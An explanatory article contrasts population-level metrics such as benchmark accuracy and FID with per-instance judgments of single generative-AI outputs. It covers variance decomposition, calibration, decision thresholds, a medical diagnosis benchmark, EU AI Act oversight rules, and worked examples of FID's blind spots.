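# Population-level metrics and per-instance judgments in evaluating generative AI

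## What a score for a model says, and does not say, about one output

A laboratory comparing this month's generative AI model with last month's wants a score for the whole model. It can use benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly, or Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large batch of generated images with a large batch of real ones. These scores are little help to a pharmacist who wants to know whether one AI-written dosage leaflet is correct.

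Accuracy and FID are *population-level metrics*, which describe a model or a whole set of its outputs rather than any one output. A *per-instance judgment* is a score or verdict on one particular output. *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Xu, Le and Samaras, 2024) makes the same distinction for images, using the terms model-wise and instance-wise metrics. A user who has to pick one picture from the thousands a model can make of a Yorkshire terrier needs an instance-wise metric. It is a mistake to read "95% accurate" as a fact about one particular answer.

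### A model, a prompt and an output

A prompt can also have a score, distinct from the scores of the model and of a single output. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time. If a model answers an arithmetic question correctly in seven of ten attempts, each output is either right or wrong, but the prompt has a success rate of 0.7. That rate is a rough estimate of the *per-prompt success probability*, the chance that the model answers that prompt correctly on a new attempt. The model's accuracy is the average of these probabilities over many prompts.

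Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts this in symbols. The score on question $i$ is

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the mean score the model would get on that question over endless attempts, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the particular attempt, which averages out to zero. With right-or-wrong grading, $x_i$ is the per-prompt success probability. If it is 0.7, a right answer means $\epsilon_i = +0.3$ and a wrong one means $\epsilon_i = -0.7$. Miller treats the benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imagined pool, and the accuracy of interest is the average of $x$ over that pool.

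A benchmark run with one answer per question gives only the scores $s_i$. A right answer might come from a question the model always gets right or from one it gets right seven times in ten, and a single attempt can't show which.

### Averages come apart, distances between sets do not

Evaluators compute accuracy from grades on single outputs. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes the procedure as three functions, which select the test items, score the model on each item, and aggregate the scores. For ordinary accuracy, they select every item, score each answer 0 or 1, and take the mean. If a model scores 95% on 1,000 questions, anyone who has kept the grades can identify the 50 wrong answers and read them.

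Sorting the grades by topic often turns something up. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares models by their "profile gap", the mean absolute difference in accuracy across categories. Imagine a test that is half law and half chemistry. One model scores 90% on law and 70% on chemistry, another scores 70% and 90%. Both average 80%, and their profile gap is 20 points. The paper found real pairs of open-weight models with similar overall accuracy and distinct profiles. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly performance spreads over subdomains on 19 benchmarks, using models from five families, and the benchmarks differed a lot. On the uneven ones, pruning the overrepresented subdomains shifted the overall score substantially, so the headline number depended in part on how many questions of each kind the benchmark happened to contain. (An accuracy of 70% on chemistry is of course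 still an average, just over fewer questions.)

FID compares the mean and covariance of image features in the generated set with those in the real set. It isn't calculated from grades for individual images, so there are none to recover, and a single image has no covariance to compare. Xu and colleagues note that FID and the related Inception Score and Kernel Inception Distance all work on sets of generations, which makes them unsuited to measuring the quality of one sample.

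More careful accounting would not give each output a fixed share of a *distribution score*, meaning a population-level metric that compares the set of generated outputs with a set of real ones. An output's effect on the score depends on the other outputs in the set. For example, let each image be a single number, and let half the real images be −1 and half +1. A generator that returns −1 and +1 matches the real set exactly, with the same mean and spread. A generator that returns +1 and +1 has the wrong mean and no spread, even though the image +1 is an exact copy of a real one in both cases. One can measure how much removing a given image changes the distance between the generated and real sets, but the answer depends on which other images remain.

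### Two models at 95%

Even when a score is an average of available grades for individual outputs, the average alone does not show which prompts a model is likely to fail on. Suppose two models, Scatter and Patch, are both 95% accurate. Scatter has a 5% chance of failing on each prompt. Patch fails on all prompts written in Welsh, which make up 5% of the total, and on no others.

If the Welsh prompts go to a human instead, Patch keeps 950 of every 1,000 prompts and answers all of them correctly. Scatter also keeps 950 but gets about 47 or 48 of them wrong, so its accuracy stays at 95%. No other rule for turning away prompts would improve Scatter's accuracy either, because it is equally likely to get any prompt wrong.

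Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, has a decomposition that captures the difference exactly. Write $A(x,\epsilon)$ for the grade on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The first term on the right, the data variance, measures how much the success probability differs between questions. The second, the prediction variance, measures how much repeated answers to one question differ. For right-or-wrong grades with a mean of 0.95, the total variance must be 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the two models split it in opposite ways.

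| | Scatter | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Success probability, Welsh prompt | 0.95 | 0 |
| Success probability, other prompt | 0.95 | 1 |
| Data variance | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Prediction variance | 0.0475 | 0 |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses the same contrast to argue that evaluators should measure reliability separately from accuracy. It argues that targeted debugging and guardrails are possible when an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks, but not when it fails on a different subset each run. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris et al., 2025) compares two driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other does better on average but fails at random. The paper judges the first system safer despite its lower average performance, because a human can take over after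 dark.

I would be wrong to conclude that Patch is always the better model to have.

Someone who can check answers reliably may well prefer Scatter, because a second attempt usually fixes a failure. The chance of two wrong answers in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Retrying doesn't help with Patch, which gets the Welsh prompt wrong every time.

A given model can also move from one side of the contrast to the other. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and Miller works through an example of lowering it. If the success probabilities on a true/false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, accuracy is 50% and the total variance is 1/4, of which 1/12 lies between questions and 1/6 within them. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every success probability becomes 0 or 1. Accuracy is still 50%, but the whole 1/4 now lies between questions. The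 failures are now repeatable but no more recognisable. Patch was easy to filter because its failures were recognisable, whereas a filter couldn't pick out a fixed 5% of prompts that shared no identifying feature.

### The ecological fallacy

Reading a group's figure as a fact about its members is an old mistake, and the standard demonstration uses the 1930 US census. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) examined illiteracy and foreign birth among people aged ten and over. About 1.30 million of the 13.2 million foreign-born people were illiterate (9.9%), compared with 2.61 million of the 84.1 million native-born (3.1%). Among individuals, then, foreign birth and illiteracy were positively correlated, at +0.118.

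Robinson then found a correlation of −0.526 across states between the percentage of people who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate. Across the country's nine census divisions, it was −0.619. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, although immigrants themselves were more often illiterate, because immigrants tended to settle where the native population was more literate. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and put the state correlation at −0.46, which is still negative.) Hanan Selvin coined the name "ecological fallacy" in 1958.

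Group percentages depend only on a table's row and column totals, while a correlation across individuals depends on the cells inside the table, and many different sets of cells fit the same totals. Suppose that out of 1,000 outputs from a model, 100 are long and 50 are wrong. Anywhere from 0 to 50 outputs could be both long and wrong, so the error rate among long outputs could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

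Robinson also gave the exact relation between the levels. Rearranged, it reads

$$r = \eta_X \eta_Y \, r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_w$$

Here $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, $r_e$ the correlation between group percentages, and $r_w$ the average correlation within groups. Each $\eta$ measures how strongly a property clusters by group. If both $\eta$ values are 0.3, the group-level correlation has a weight of 0.09 and the within-group correlation a weight of 0.91, so the group-level correlation contributes little to $r$.

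The same reversal could easily arise with models. Across ten models, those that write longer answers might be more accurate because bigger models produce both longer and more accurate answers. Within each model, though, longer answers might be more likely to be wrong. A user who trusted a long answer because of the pattern across models would be making Robinson's mistake.

A model's 95% accuracy on a set of prompts is a good reason to choose it over a model that scores lower on the same set. It is also a sound estimate of the chance that the model will answer correctly on a prompt drawn at random from that set. Knowing more about the prompt, such as that it is in Welsh, can change the estimate. Deciding which narrower group of prompts to base the new estimate on is known as the reference class problem.

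### Base rates, checks and confidence

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The *base rate* of wrong outputs, their share before anyone applies a check, is 5%. A checking program flags 40 of the 50 wrong outputs and lets through 855 of the 950 right ones. Its *sensitivity*, the share of wrong outputs it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of right outputs it lets through, is 90%. It also flags 95 right outputs, so only 40 of its 135 flags are correct. That proportion depends on the base rate as well as on the check.

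Many systems attach a confidence to each answer instead of a flag. *Calibration* is how closely a stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, among all answers given that confidence. If a model states 80% on 200 answers, 160 of them should be right. *Discrimination* is how well a score ranks good outputs above bad ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

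Suppose a forecaster knows only the base rate and gives each of the 1,000 outputs a 95% chance of being right. Exactly 950 are right, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But they can't help anyone decide which outputs to hold back, because every output gets the same forecast. All 950 × 50 = 47,500 pairs of a right and a wrong output are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, depends on both properties, and lower is better. As Pacchiardi and colleagues note, always stating the base rate $q$ gives a score of $q(1-q)$. This is the total variance, which is 0.0475 here, as in the table above. A forecaster who sees only the prompt can do no better than state its success probability, which gives an expected Brier score equal to the prediction variance. For Scatter this is 0.0475, so no such forecaster can improve on the constant forecast.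 For Patch it is 0, which anyone who can recognise Welsh can achieve. This limit doesn't apply to a checker who also reads the output, since a wrong sum may be visibly wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues compare two code-review agents. Agent A states 70% confidence in every review, while Agent B states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If 70% of each agent's reviews are right, A's Brier score is 0.21 and B's is about 0.029. A is better calibrated than B because its confidence matches its accuracy, whereas B's 95% reviews are always right and its 30% reviews are always wrong. The paper nevertheless describes B as well calibrated. B is still far more useful than A, because it always gives right reviews higher confidence than wrong ones.

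Real systems have improved more in calibration than in discrimination. The same researchers asked 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their own confidence after finishing each task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, though that trend rests on only 26 tasks. On GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks, discrimination did not generally improve, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

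Predicting failure from the prompt alone looks harder still, at least with simple tools. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 language models, none later than 2024, with classifiers that read the question and forecast whether the model would get it right. Most of the 492 pairings did about as well as guessing, and only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7. The best pairing's most confident misses were on short questions, many of which seemed straightforward. Either the prompts held few signs of when these models would fail, or the classifiers could not detect those signs.

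All such figures come from past cases, and applying them to a new case requires an assumption. This is usually *exchangeability*, which means that the past cases and the new one could swap places without changing their joint distribution. Suppose 99 past outputs and one new output each have a risk score, with no ties. If the 100 outputs are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of having the highest score. This reasoning fails if the past outputs all answered English prompts and the new one answers a Welsh prompt.

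Calibration can also fail without any change in the model. If the share of Welsh prompts rises from 5% to 20%, Scatter still scores 95% but Patch drops to 80%, so a forecaster who keeps predicting 95% for Patch is no longer calibrated. Pacchiardi and colleagues saw a similar loss when they fitted their classifiers on the MMLU-Pro benchmark and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard. The forecasts got worse, and calibration declined most.

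## Deciding which level of evidence a decision needs

The laboratory comparing two models and the pharmacist holding one dosage leaflet need different evidence because they are making different decisions. Five questions about a decision are usually enough to determine which kind of evidence it needs.

1. Does the decision concern a model or one output?
2. Do the harms average out across users?
3. Can someone undo the act afterwards?
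4. Can the system abstain, or pass the case to a person?
5. How many outputs will there be?

### Working through the questions

Someone choosing a model can't inspect the answers it will give next year, so a population-level metric is the only evidence available. It is also the right kind of evidence, provided the test prompts resemble the ones the model will be given. Once the model has produced an output, someone making a decision about that output can read it instead of relying on the model's average score.

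Whether harms average out depends on how they are distributed across users and how serious each one is. Suppose 100 users each send 20 prompts to a model that fails 5% of the time, so the provider expects 100 failures in 2,000 answers. If the failures are random, each user can expect one. If the model instead fails only on Welsh, and five users write only in Welsh while the rest never use it, those five get 20 failures each and the other 95 get none. Random failures average out when each is a minor annoyance, because every user bears about the same small burden. Failures concentrated on a few users don't average out. Random failures don't either if a single one can do grave harm, because 19 correct answers don't help someone who took the wrong dose because of the twentieth.

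Reversibility changes how much risk is tolerable. Let $G$ be the gain from a right act, $L$ the loss from a wrong one in the same units, and $p$ the chance that this act is wrong. Acting beats doing nothing when $(1-p)G > pL$, which rearranges to

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, tidies a disk and saves its owner one minute with each correct deletion. If a wrongly deleted file takes nine minutes to restore from the recycle bin, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and an agent that is wrong 5% of the time can go ahead on its average. If deletion is permanent and the file takes 999 minutes to recreate, the threshold is 0.1%. The agent's average is now fifty times too high, so the owner needs evidence that this deletion is far safer than the usual one. (The rule adds up gains and losses as though the same person bore both, so it suits only harms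 that average out.)

Scoring each output is useful only if someone can act on a low score. The checking program described earlier flagged 135 of 1,000 outputs, and 40 of those were wrong. If staff rewrite the flagged outputs, 10 of the 865 sent out unchanged are wrong, an error rate of 1.2% instead of 5%. At four minutes each, the rewrites take nine hours. Live captions have to appear within a second or two, so staff can't rewrite them first, and the same flags could at most trigger a warning beside a doubtful line.

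Volume matters because a provider sees the whole stream of outputs and a user sees very little of it. At one failure per million outputs, a service that produces 100 million outputs a day should expect

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 100 \text{ failures a day}$$

or 36,500 a year. Someone who reads 10,000 outputs a year has about a 1% chance of meeting even one of them, if failures are independent. The expected total doesn't need that assumption, but its timing does, and all 36,500 could arrive in one bad afternoon after a faulty update.

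The same arithmetic applies to conventional software. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each came up once in roughly 5,000 years of use. With 5,000 machines running the program, such a fault appears about once a year.

### Six decisions

| Decision | Concerns | Do harms average out? | Can someone undo it? | Can it abstain or pass on? | Outputs | Evidence that suffices |
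|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an image generator | The model | Yes | Yes, by switching | Yes, the user discards the image | Thousands | Population-level |
| Publishing synthetic patient records | The set and each record | Statistical errors do, privacy breaches don't | No | Yes, by dropping a record | Thousands, once | Both |
| Passing an AI-drafted radiology report to a doctor | One output | No | Yes, until the doctor signs | Yes, the doctor writes it instead | Hundreds a day | Both |
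| Blocking a chat reply | One output | No | A wrong block, yes; a harmful reply, no | Yes | Up to 100 million a day | Both |
| Letting an agent take an irreversible action | One output | No | No | Yes, by asking first | A few per task | Per-instance |
| Releasing a model | The model | Partly | A hosted model, yes; published weights, no | Yes, by delaying or limiting release | Up to 100 million a day | Population-level, by user group and severity |

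An average is enough for choosing the image generator because the buyer will look at every picture anyway and can throw the bad ones away in seconds. A company that prints one of those pictures on 50,000 cereal boxes must also decide whether that particular picture is good enough, and the generator's FID doesn't help with that decision.

Researchers who use synthetic patient records want the overall patterns, such as how blood pressure rises with age, and a distribution score measures how well the set preserves them. A good score doesn't show that patients' privacy is protected, because a generator that copied its training records would match the real data almost perfectly and expose everyone in it. Before release, the publisher therefore also has to check each record's *authenticity*, meaning whether it is new and not a near copy of a training example, since nobody can recall a file that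 others have downloaded.

For the radiology report, the hospital needs a score for each draft and a collection of past drafts with doctors' verdicts, which it uses to choose a cut-off score. Some methods set the cut-off so that the average share of bad reports among those passed on stays below a chosen limit. The doctor who reads the draft is a further but imperfect check. Zhao cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues in which participants overlooked some errors in language models' answers, particularly on difficult questions.

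A chat filter judges replies one at a time, but its operator needs to know the base rate of harmful replies to choose a sensible threshold, because when harm is rare, most blocked replies may be harmless. Wrongly blocking a reply is also easier to repair than wrongly allowing one, since a user can rephrase a harmless question but the operator can't take back instructions for making a poison once someone has read them.

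As with the permanent deletion, the owner of an agent about to pay an invoice needs evidence about that particular payment: a check of the payee and the amount against the invoice, a dry run, or a person's approval. If none of these brings the risk under the threshold, the agent should stop and ask. The agent's average success rate was useful earlier, when the owner was deciding whether to use an agent at all, but it can mislead even there. Zhao points out that assessments of agents must count unacceptable side effects along the way, even when the final response looks correct.

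A developer deciding whether to release a model can't inspect its future outputs, so the evidence has to be population-level. The developer needs an upper bound on the rate of severe failures for each large group of users, multiplied by the expected volume, rather than an overall accuracy figure. One transcript can still be enough to stop a release. A tester who gets working instructions for a nerve agent from the model has shown that it can produce them, however well it behaves on a million other prompts. A single transcript doesn't show how often ordinary users would get the same result.

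### From a benchmark to a working service

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which diagnoses patients step by step. It simulates a panel of clinical experts who collaborate on a case, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system starts with a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. It then asks questions and orders tests, one turn at a time. A second program, the gatekeeper, replies from the full case file and generates a realistic result when the file has none. Once the system gives its final diagnosis, a judge scores it against the known answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

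EconoTimes reported in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A cheaper version of the system scored 81% on the complex cases.

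Gaps this large are strong evidence for choosing MAI-DxO over an individual physician on cases like these, but they can't be used to identify which diagnoses are wrong. The system misdiagnoses about 17 of every 100 complex cases, and the judge can identify those errors only because it is given the correct diagnosis, which nobody has when treating a patient. Sorting cases by kind hardly helps, since the system's accuracy is 83% on complex cases and 80% on the other kind.

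The choice of system also depends on how closely real patients resemble the simulated ones. None of the journal's patients turns out to be healthy, so those cases can't show how often the system would diagnose disease in a healthy person. The comparison left out specialist teams, and the simulations didn't measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently.

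Zhao's paper explains why such a study is needed even after an excellent benchmark result. A benchmark score summarises behaviour on selected tasks, whereas operational reliability is the probability that a service will do what its users require, without failure, in future use under stated conditions. Estimating that probability calls for acceptance testing, which samples cases as they would occur in use, like a driving examination. Debug testing looks for faults and so favours hard or suspicious cases, as a driving instructor makes a learner repeat the difficult manoeuvres. A hard benchmark resembles debug testing, so its failure rate can be far above or below the rate that a particular user meets.

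The link between the two is the *operational profile*, written $P_{op}$, which gives the probability of each kind of request in actual use. In the simplest case, where the system always responds to request $x$ in the same way, let $O(x)$ be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The probability that the next request fails is then

$$\sum_x O(x)\,P_{op}(x)$$

The same software can therefore be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's tasks were like those in the first test and 10% were like those in the second, the model would fail on about 13% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would fail on about 41%.

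Even a correct mix of tasks leaves out some variation, because people phrase the same request in different ways. Sclar and colleagues changed the format of prompts without changing their meaning, and the accuracy of the 2023 model LLaMA-2-13B moved by as much as 76 percentage points. Those experiments don't show how often users choose the formats that lower accuracy, so an evaluator would have to find out which formats people use.

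Zhao illustrates the final step with an invented customer-support service. The operator will accept it only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures, such as materially wrong billing advice, is below 2.5% of conversations. The estimate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the operator rejects the service, although the true rate may well be under the limit. With the standard exact method, 12 failures in 667 independent conversations would give these figures. If the operator had found 27 failures in 1,500 conversations, also 1.8%, the bound would have been just under 2.5% and the service would have passed. If many of the conversations concern the same billing fault, they provide less information than the same number of independent conversations, and the upper bound has to be higher.

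Zhao presents this as a research programme, and nobody has yet validated the whole chain. The argument about what a benchmark score lacks doesn't depend on that validation. Passing such a test still supports only a population-level claim, though one about the right population. Zhao also warns that a low average failure probability does not by itself establish safety, which requires a separate analysis of possible harms and who is exposed to them.

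### Can an average justify a harm to one person?

Some people object to any use of averages where a mistake could seriously hurt someone. Other patients' correct diagnoses don't help a patient whose diagnosis is wrong, and she can reasonably ask why the system was trusted in her case. A better average also doesn't mean that everyone is better off. If a physician correctly diagnoses 36 of 100 complex cases and MAI-DxO correctly diagnoses 83 of the same 100, the system could be wrong in anywhere from 0 to 17 of the cases the physician got right.

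Defenders of averages reply that medicine already relies on them, since regulators approve drugs on evidence from groups of patients. If a drug cuts deaths over five years from 10% to 8%, it saves two patients in every hundred, but nobody can tell which two. Human experts offer no guarantee in individual cases either. The physicians in Microsoft's study were wrong in 64% of the complex cases even with references, and nothing marked which of their answers were wrong. If a hospital rejected every system that lacked such a guarantee, it would have to reject its doctors by the same standard.

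This reply answers the demand for a guarantee, but the comparison with drugs also supports part of the objection. Approval allows doctors to prescribe a drug but doesn't require them to give it to everyone. Before prescribing, a doctor asks about allergies and other medicines, and afterwards watches for side effects and may stop the treatment. The use of drugs is acceptable because doctors combine population evidence with judgment about each patient. When a model is deployed on its average performance alone and nobody looks at the individual case, that judgment is missing.

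A model's blind spot can also affect more patients than one doctor's, because it can recur in every hospital that uses the model.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could have identified the risky cases with reasonable effort. If a two-minute check would have caught the wrong diagnosis, the system's good average hardly justifies skipping it. When no available check separates the wrong diagnoses from the right ones, the average is the best estimate there is, and refusing to act on it also harms the patients whom the more accurate system would have diagnosed correctly. Better measurement won't settle the remaining dispute about fairness, since some people hold that a small group should not bear grave harms even when total harm falls.

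### Both levels in the EU AI Act

European law requires evidence about the system as a whole and control over individual outputs. The EU AI Act applies these requirements to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI used as a safety component of regulated products. Under Article 15, such a system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and its instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics behind it, which are population-level metrics.

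Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

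A loan officer who can overrule a tool, and knows it is 95% accurate, still needs a per-instance judgment to tell which recommendations are among the 5% that are wrong. Article 14 requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but they can be aware of it and still not know which recommendations are wrong. To find those, the officer needs either the applicant's file and time to read it, or a score on each recommendation that actually separates good ones from bad.

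Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a week before that date. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, and both articles are in Section 2. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to a Council statement in *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

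## Computing and reading a distribution score

A buyer choosing an image generator can rely on a population-level metric, which for most of the past decade has been FID. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to measure how closely a generator's images match real ones.

### From images to one number

The calculation takes four steps.

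1. Run each real image through Inception-v3, a classifier that learned 1,000 categories from about a million photographs in the ImageNet collection. Just before its final classification step, the network reduces the image to 2,048 numbers, which are the image's *features*.
2. Calculate the mean of the real features, $\mu_r$, and their covariance, $\Sigma_r$. The covariance is a 2,048 × 2,048 table showing how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
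3. Generate a large set of images, usually 50,000, and calculate their mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$ in the same way.
4. Combine the four quantities:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term containing it is zero when the two covariances are equal.

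The same formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, which is the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. But Inception features aren't Gaussian. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues ran three standard tests on the features of 30,000 photographs, and all three overwhelmingly rejected a Gaussian distribution. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) calls FID a "computationally convenient Gaussian proxy". When the features aren't Gaussian, the formula gives only a lower bound on the true distance, so a score of 0 doesn't prove that two sets match.

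Heusel and colleagues used only the mean and covariance for practical reasons. To check that FID tracked visible damage, they added increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to photographs of celebrities' faces. FID rose steadily with each kind of damage, while the older inception score didn't track it consistently.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose an image has one feature instead of 2,048. The covariances are then just the variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$, and the trace term becomes $\sigma_r^2+\sigma_g^2-2\sigma_r\sigma_g$, so

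$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

Let the real data follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model A draws from this distribution, except that one output in 1,000 is 10, an absurd value comparable to a face with three mouths. Model B never produces such a value, but every output is 0.1 too high, like a faint yellow tint on every picture.

Model A's mean is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. The average of its squared outputs is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099, which makes its variance 1.099 − 0.01² = 1.0989 and its standard deviation about 1.0483. Its score is therefore

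$$0.01^2 + 0.0483^2 \approx 0.0024$$

Model B has the right standard deviation and a mean of 0.1, so it scores 0.1² = 0.01. Lower is better, so the model that occasionally gives an absurd value beats Model B by a factor of four. Even if it gave that value twice in 1,000 outputs, it would score 0.0093, which is still better than Model B.

That ranking may suit someone who checks every picture and discards the bad ones, since the rest of Model A's output is perfect, but it is wrong for someone who publishes pictures automatically.

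Two more generators are useful for comparison. Constant returns 0 every time, while Coin returns −1 or +1 with equal probability.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 | 1.048 | 0.0024 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Why one image has no FID

The formula requires a covariance, which a single image doesn't have. Setting the spread to zero doesn't produce a sensible quality score. In the one-dimensional example, an output $x$ would then score $x^2 + 1$. Real data points would score 2 on average, 200 times as bad as Model B's score, and the best score would go to the blandest output, $x = 0$.

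One can still ask how much an extra image changes the score of a large set. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, did this by adding one image with features $f$ to 49,999 others. With $N$ = 50,000, the new mean and covariance are

$$\mu_g' = \tfrac{N-1}{N}\,\mu_g + \tfrac{1}{N}f, \qquad \Sigma_g' = \tfrac{N-2}{N-1}\,\Sigma_g + \tfrac{1}{N}(f-\mu_g)^{\top}(f-\mu_g)$$

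One new image in a set of 50,000 has a weight of 1/50,000 in both the mean and the covariance. Suppose a one-dimensional feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both the reference set and 49,999 outputs. Adding one output with the extreme value of 10 changes the outputs' mean to 0.0002 and their standard deviation to about 1.001, which raises FID from 0 to about 0.000001.

An absurd output can even move the score in the wrong direction. Adding 10 to a large set from Model B raises its score from 0.01 to about 0.01004, but adding −10 lowers it to about 0.00996 because it moves the mean closer to 0.

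Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used these updates to map which parts of an added image affected FID most. On generated portraits, these parts were mostly outside the face, on objects such as seat belts and bow ties. ImageNet has categories for those objects but none for faces.

### Inception score, KID and CMMD

The *inception score*, which is older than FID, leaves out the real images. It uses the probabilities that Inception-v3 assigns to its 1,000 categories. Writing $p(y_k \mid x_i)$ for the probability of category $k$ given image $i$, and $p(y_k)$ for the average of that probability over all $m$ generated images, the score is

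$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k} p(y_k \mid x_i)\,\log\frac{p(y_k \mid x_i)}{p(y_k)}\right)$$

A higher score is better. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many categories. A generator that could produce only one picture for each of the 1,000 categories could get the maximum score of 1,000.

*Kernel Inception Distance* (KID) keeps the Inception features and replaces the formula. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proposed it partly because FID is biased: estimates from small sets come out too high on average, and no unbiased estimator exists. In one dimension, two sets of 100 draws from N(0,1) have an average FID of about 0.03 against each other, three times Model B's true score, although both sets are real. KID has a simple unbiased estimator. It is a squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares similarities within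 and between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{E}[k(x,x')] + \operatorname{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\operatorname{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two real images, $y$ and $y'$ are the features of two generated images, and the *kernel* $k$ measures similarity. KID uses $k(x,y) = (x^\top y/d + 1)^3$, where $d$ is the number of features.

CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed, changes both the features and the kernel. Its features come from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, and its Gaussian kernel makes the distance zero only when the two feature distributions are identical. The researchers tested it on two versions of Muse, a text-to-image model, one of which they had stopped early to make its pictures worse. Human raters preferred the full version in 92.5% of comparisons and the early-stopped one in 6.9%. CMMD also ranked the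 full version higher, but FID ranked the early-stopped version higher (18.42 against 21.40, where lower is better), as did KID. Every early-stopped version of Muse that they tried scored better than the full version on FID, so the experiment shows that FID rankings can differ from human preferences but not how often they do.

A Gaussian kernel doesn't solve the problem of Model A. Model A's distribution differs from the real one in only a thousandth of its outputs, and the formula squares that fraction. With a kernel of width 1, the squared MMD is about 0.0000016 for Model A and about 0.0019 for Model B, so the model with the absurd outputs now scores better by a factor of more than 1,000.

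### Visual noise that scores better than photographs

In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels to bring the mean and covariance of their Inception features close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The adjusted images still looked like noise. Their FID was 24.7, while 512 real photographs that Chen held out of the reference set scored 58.6.

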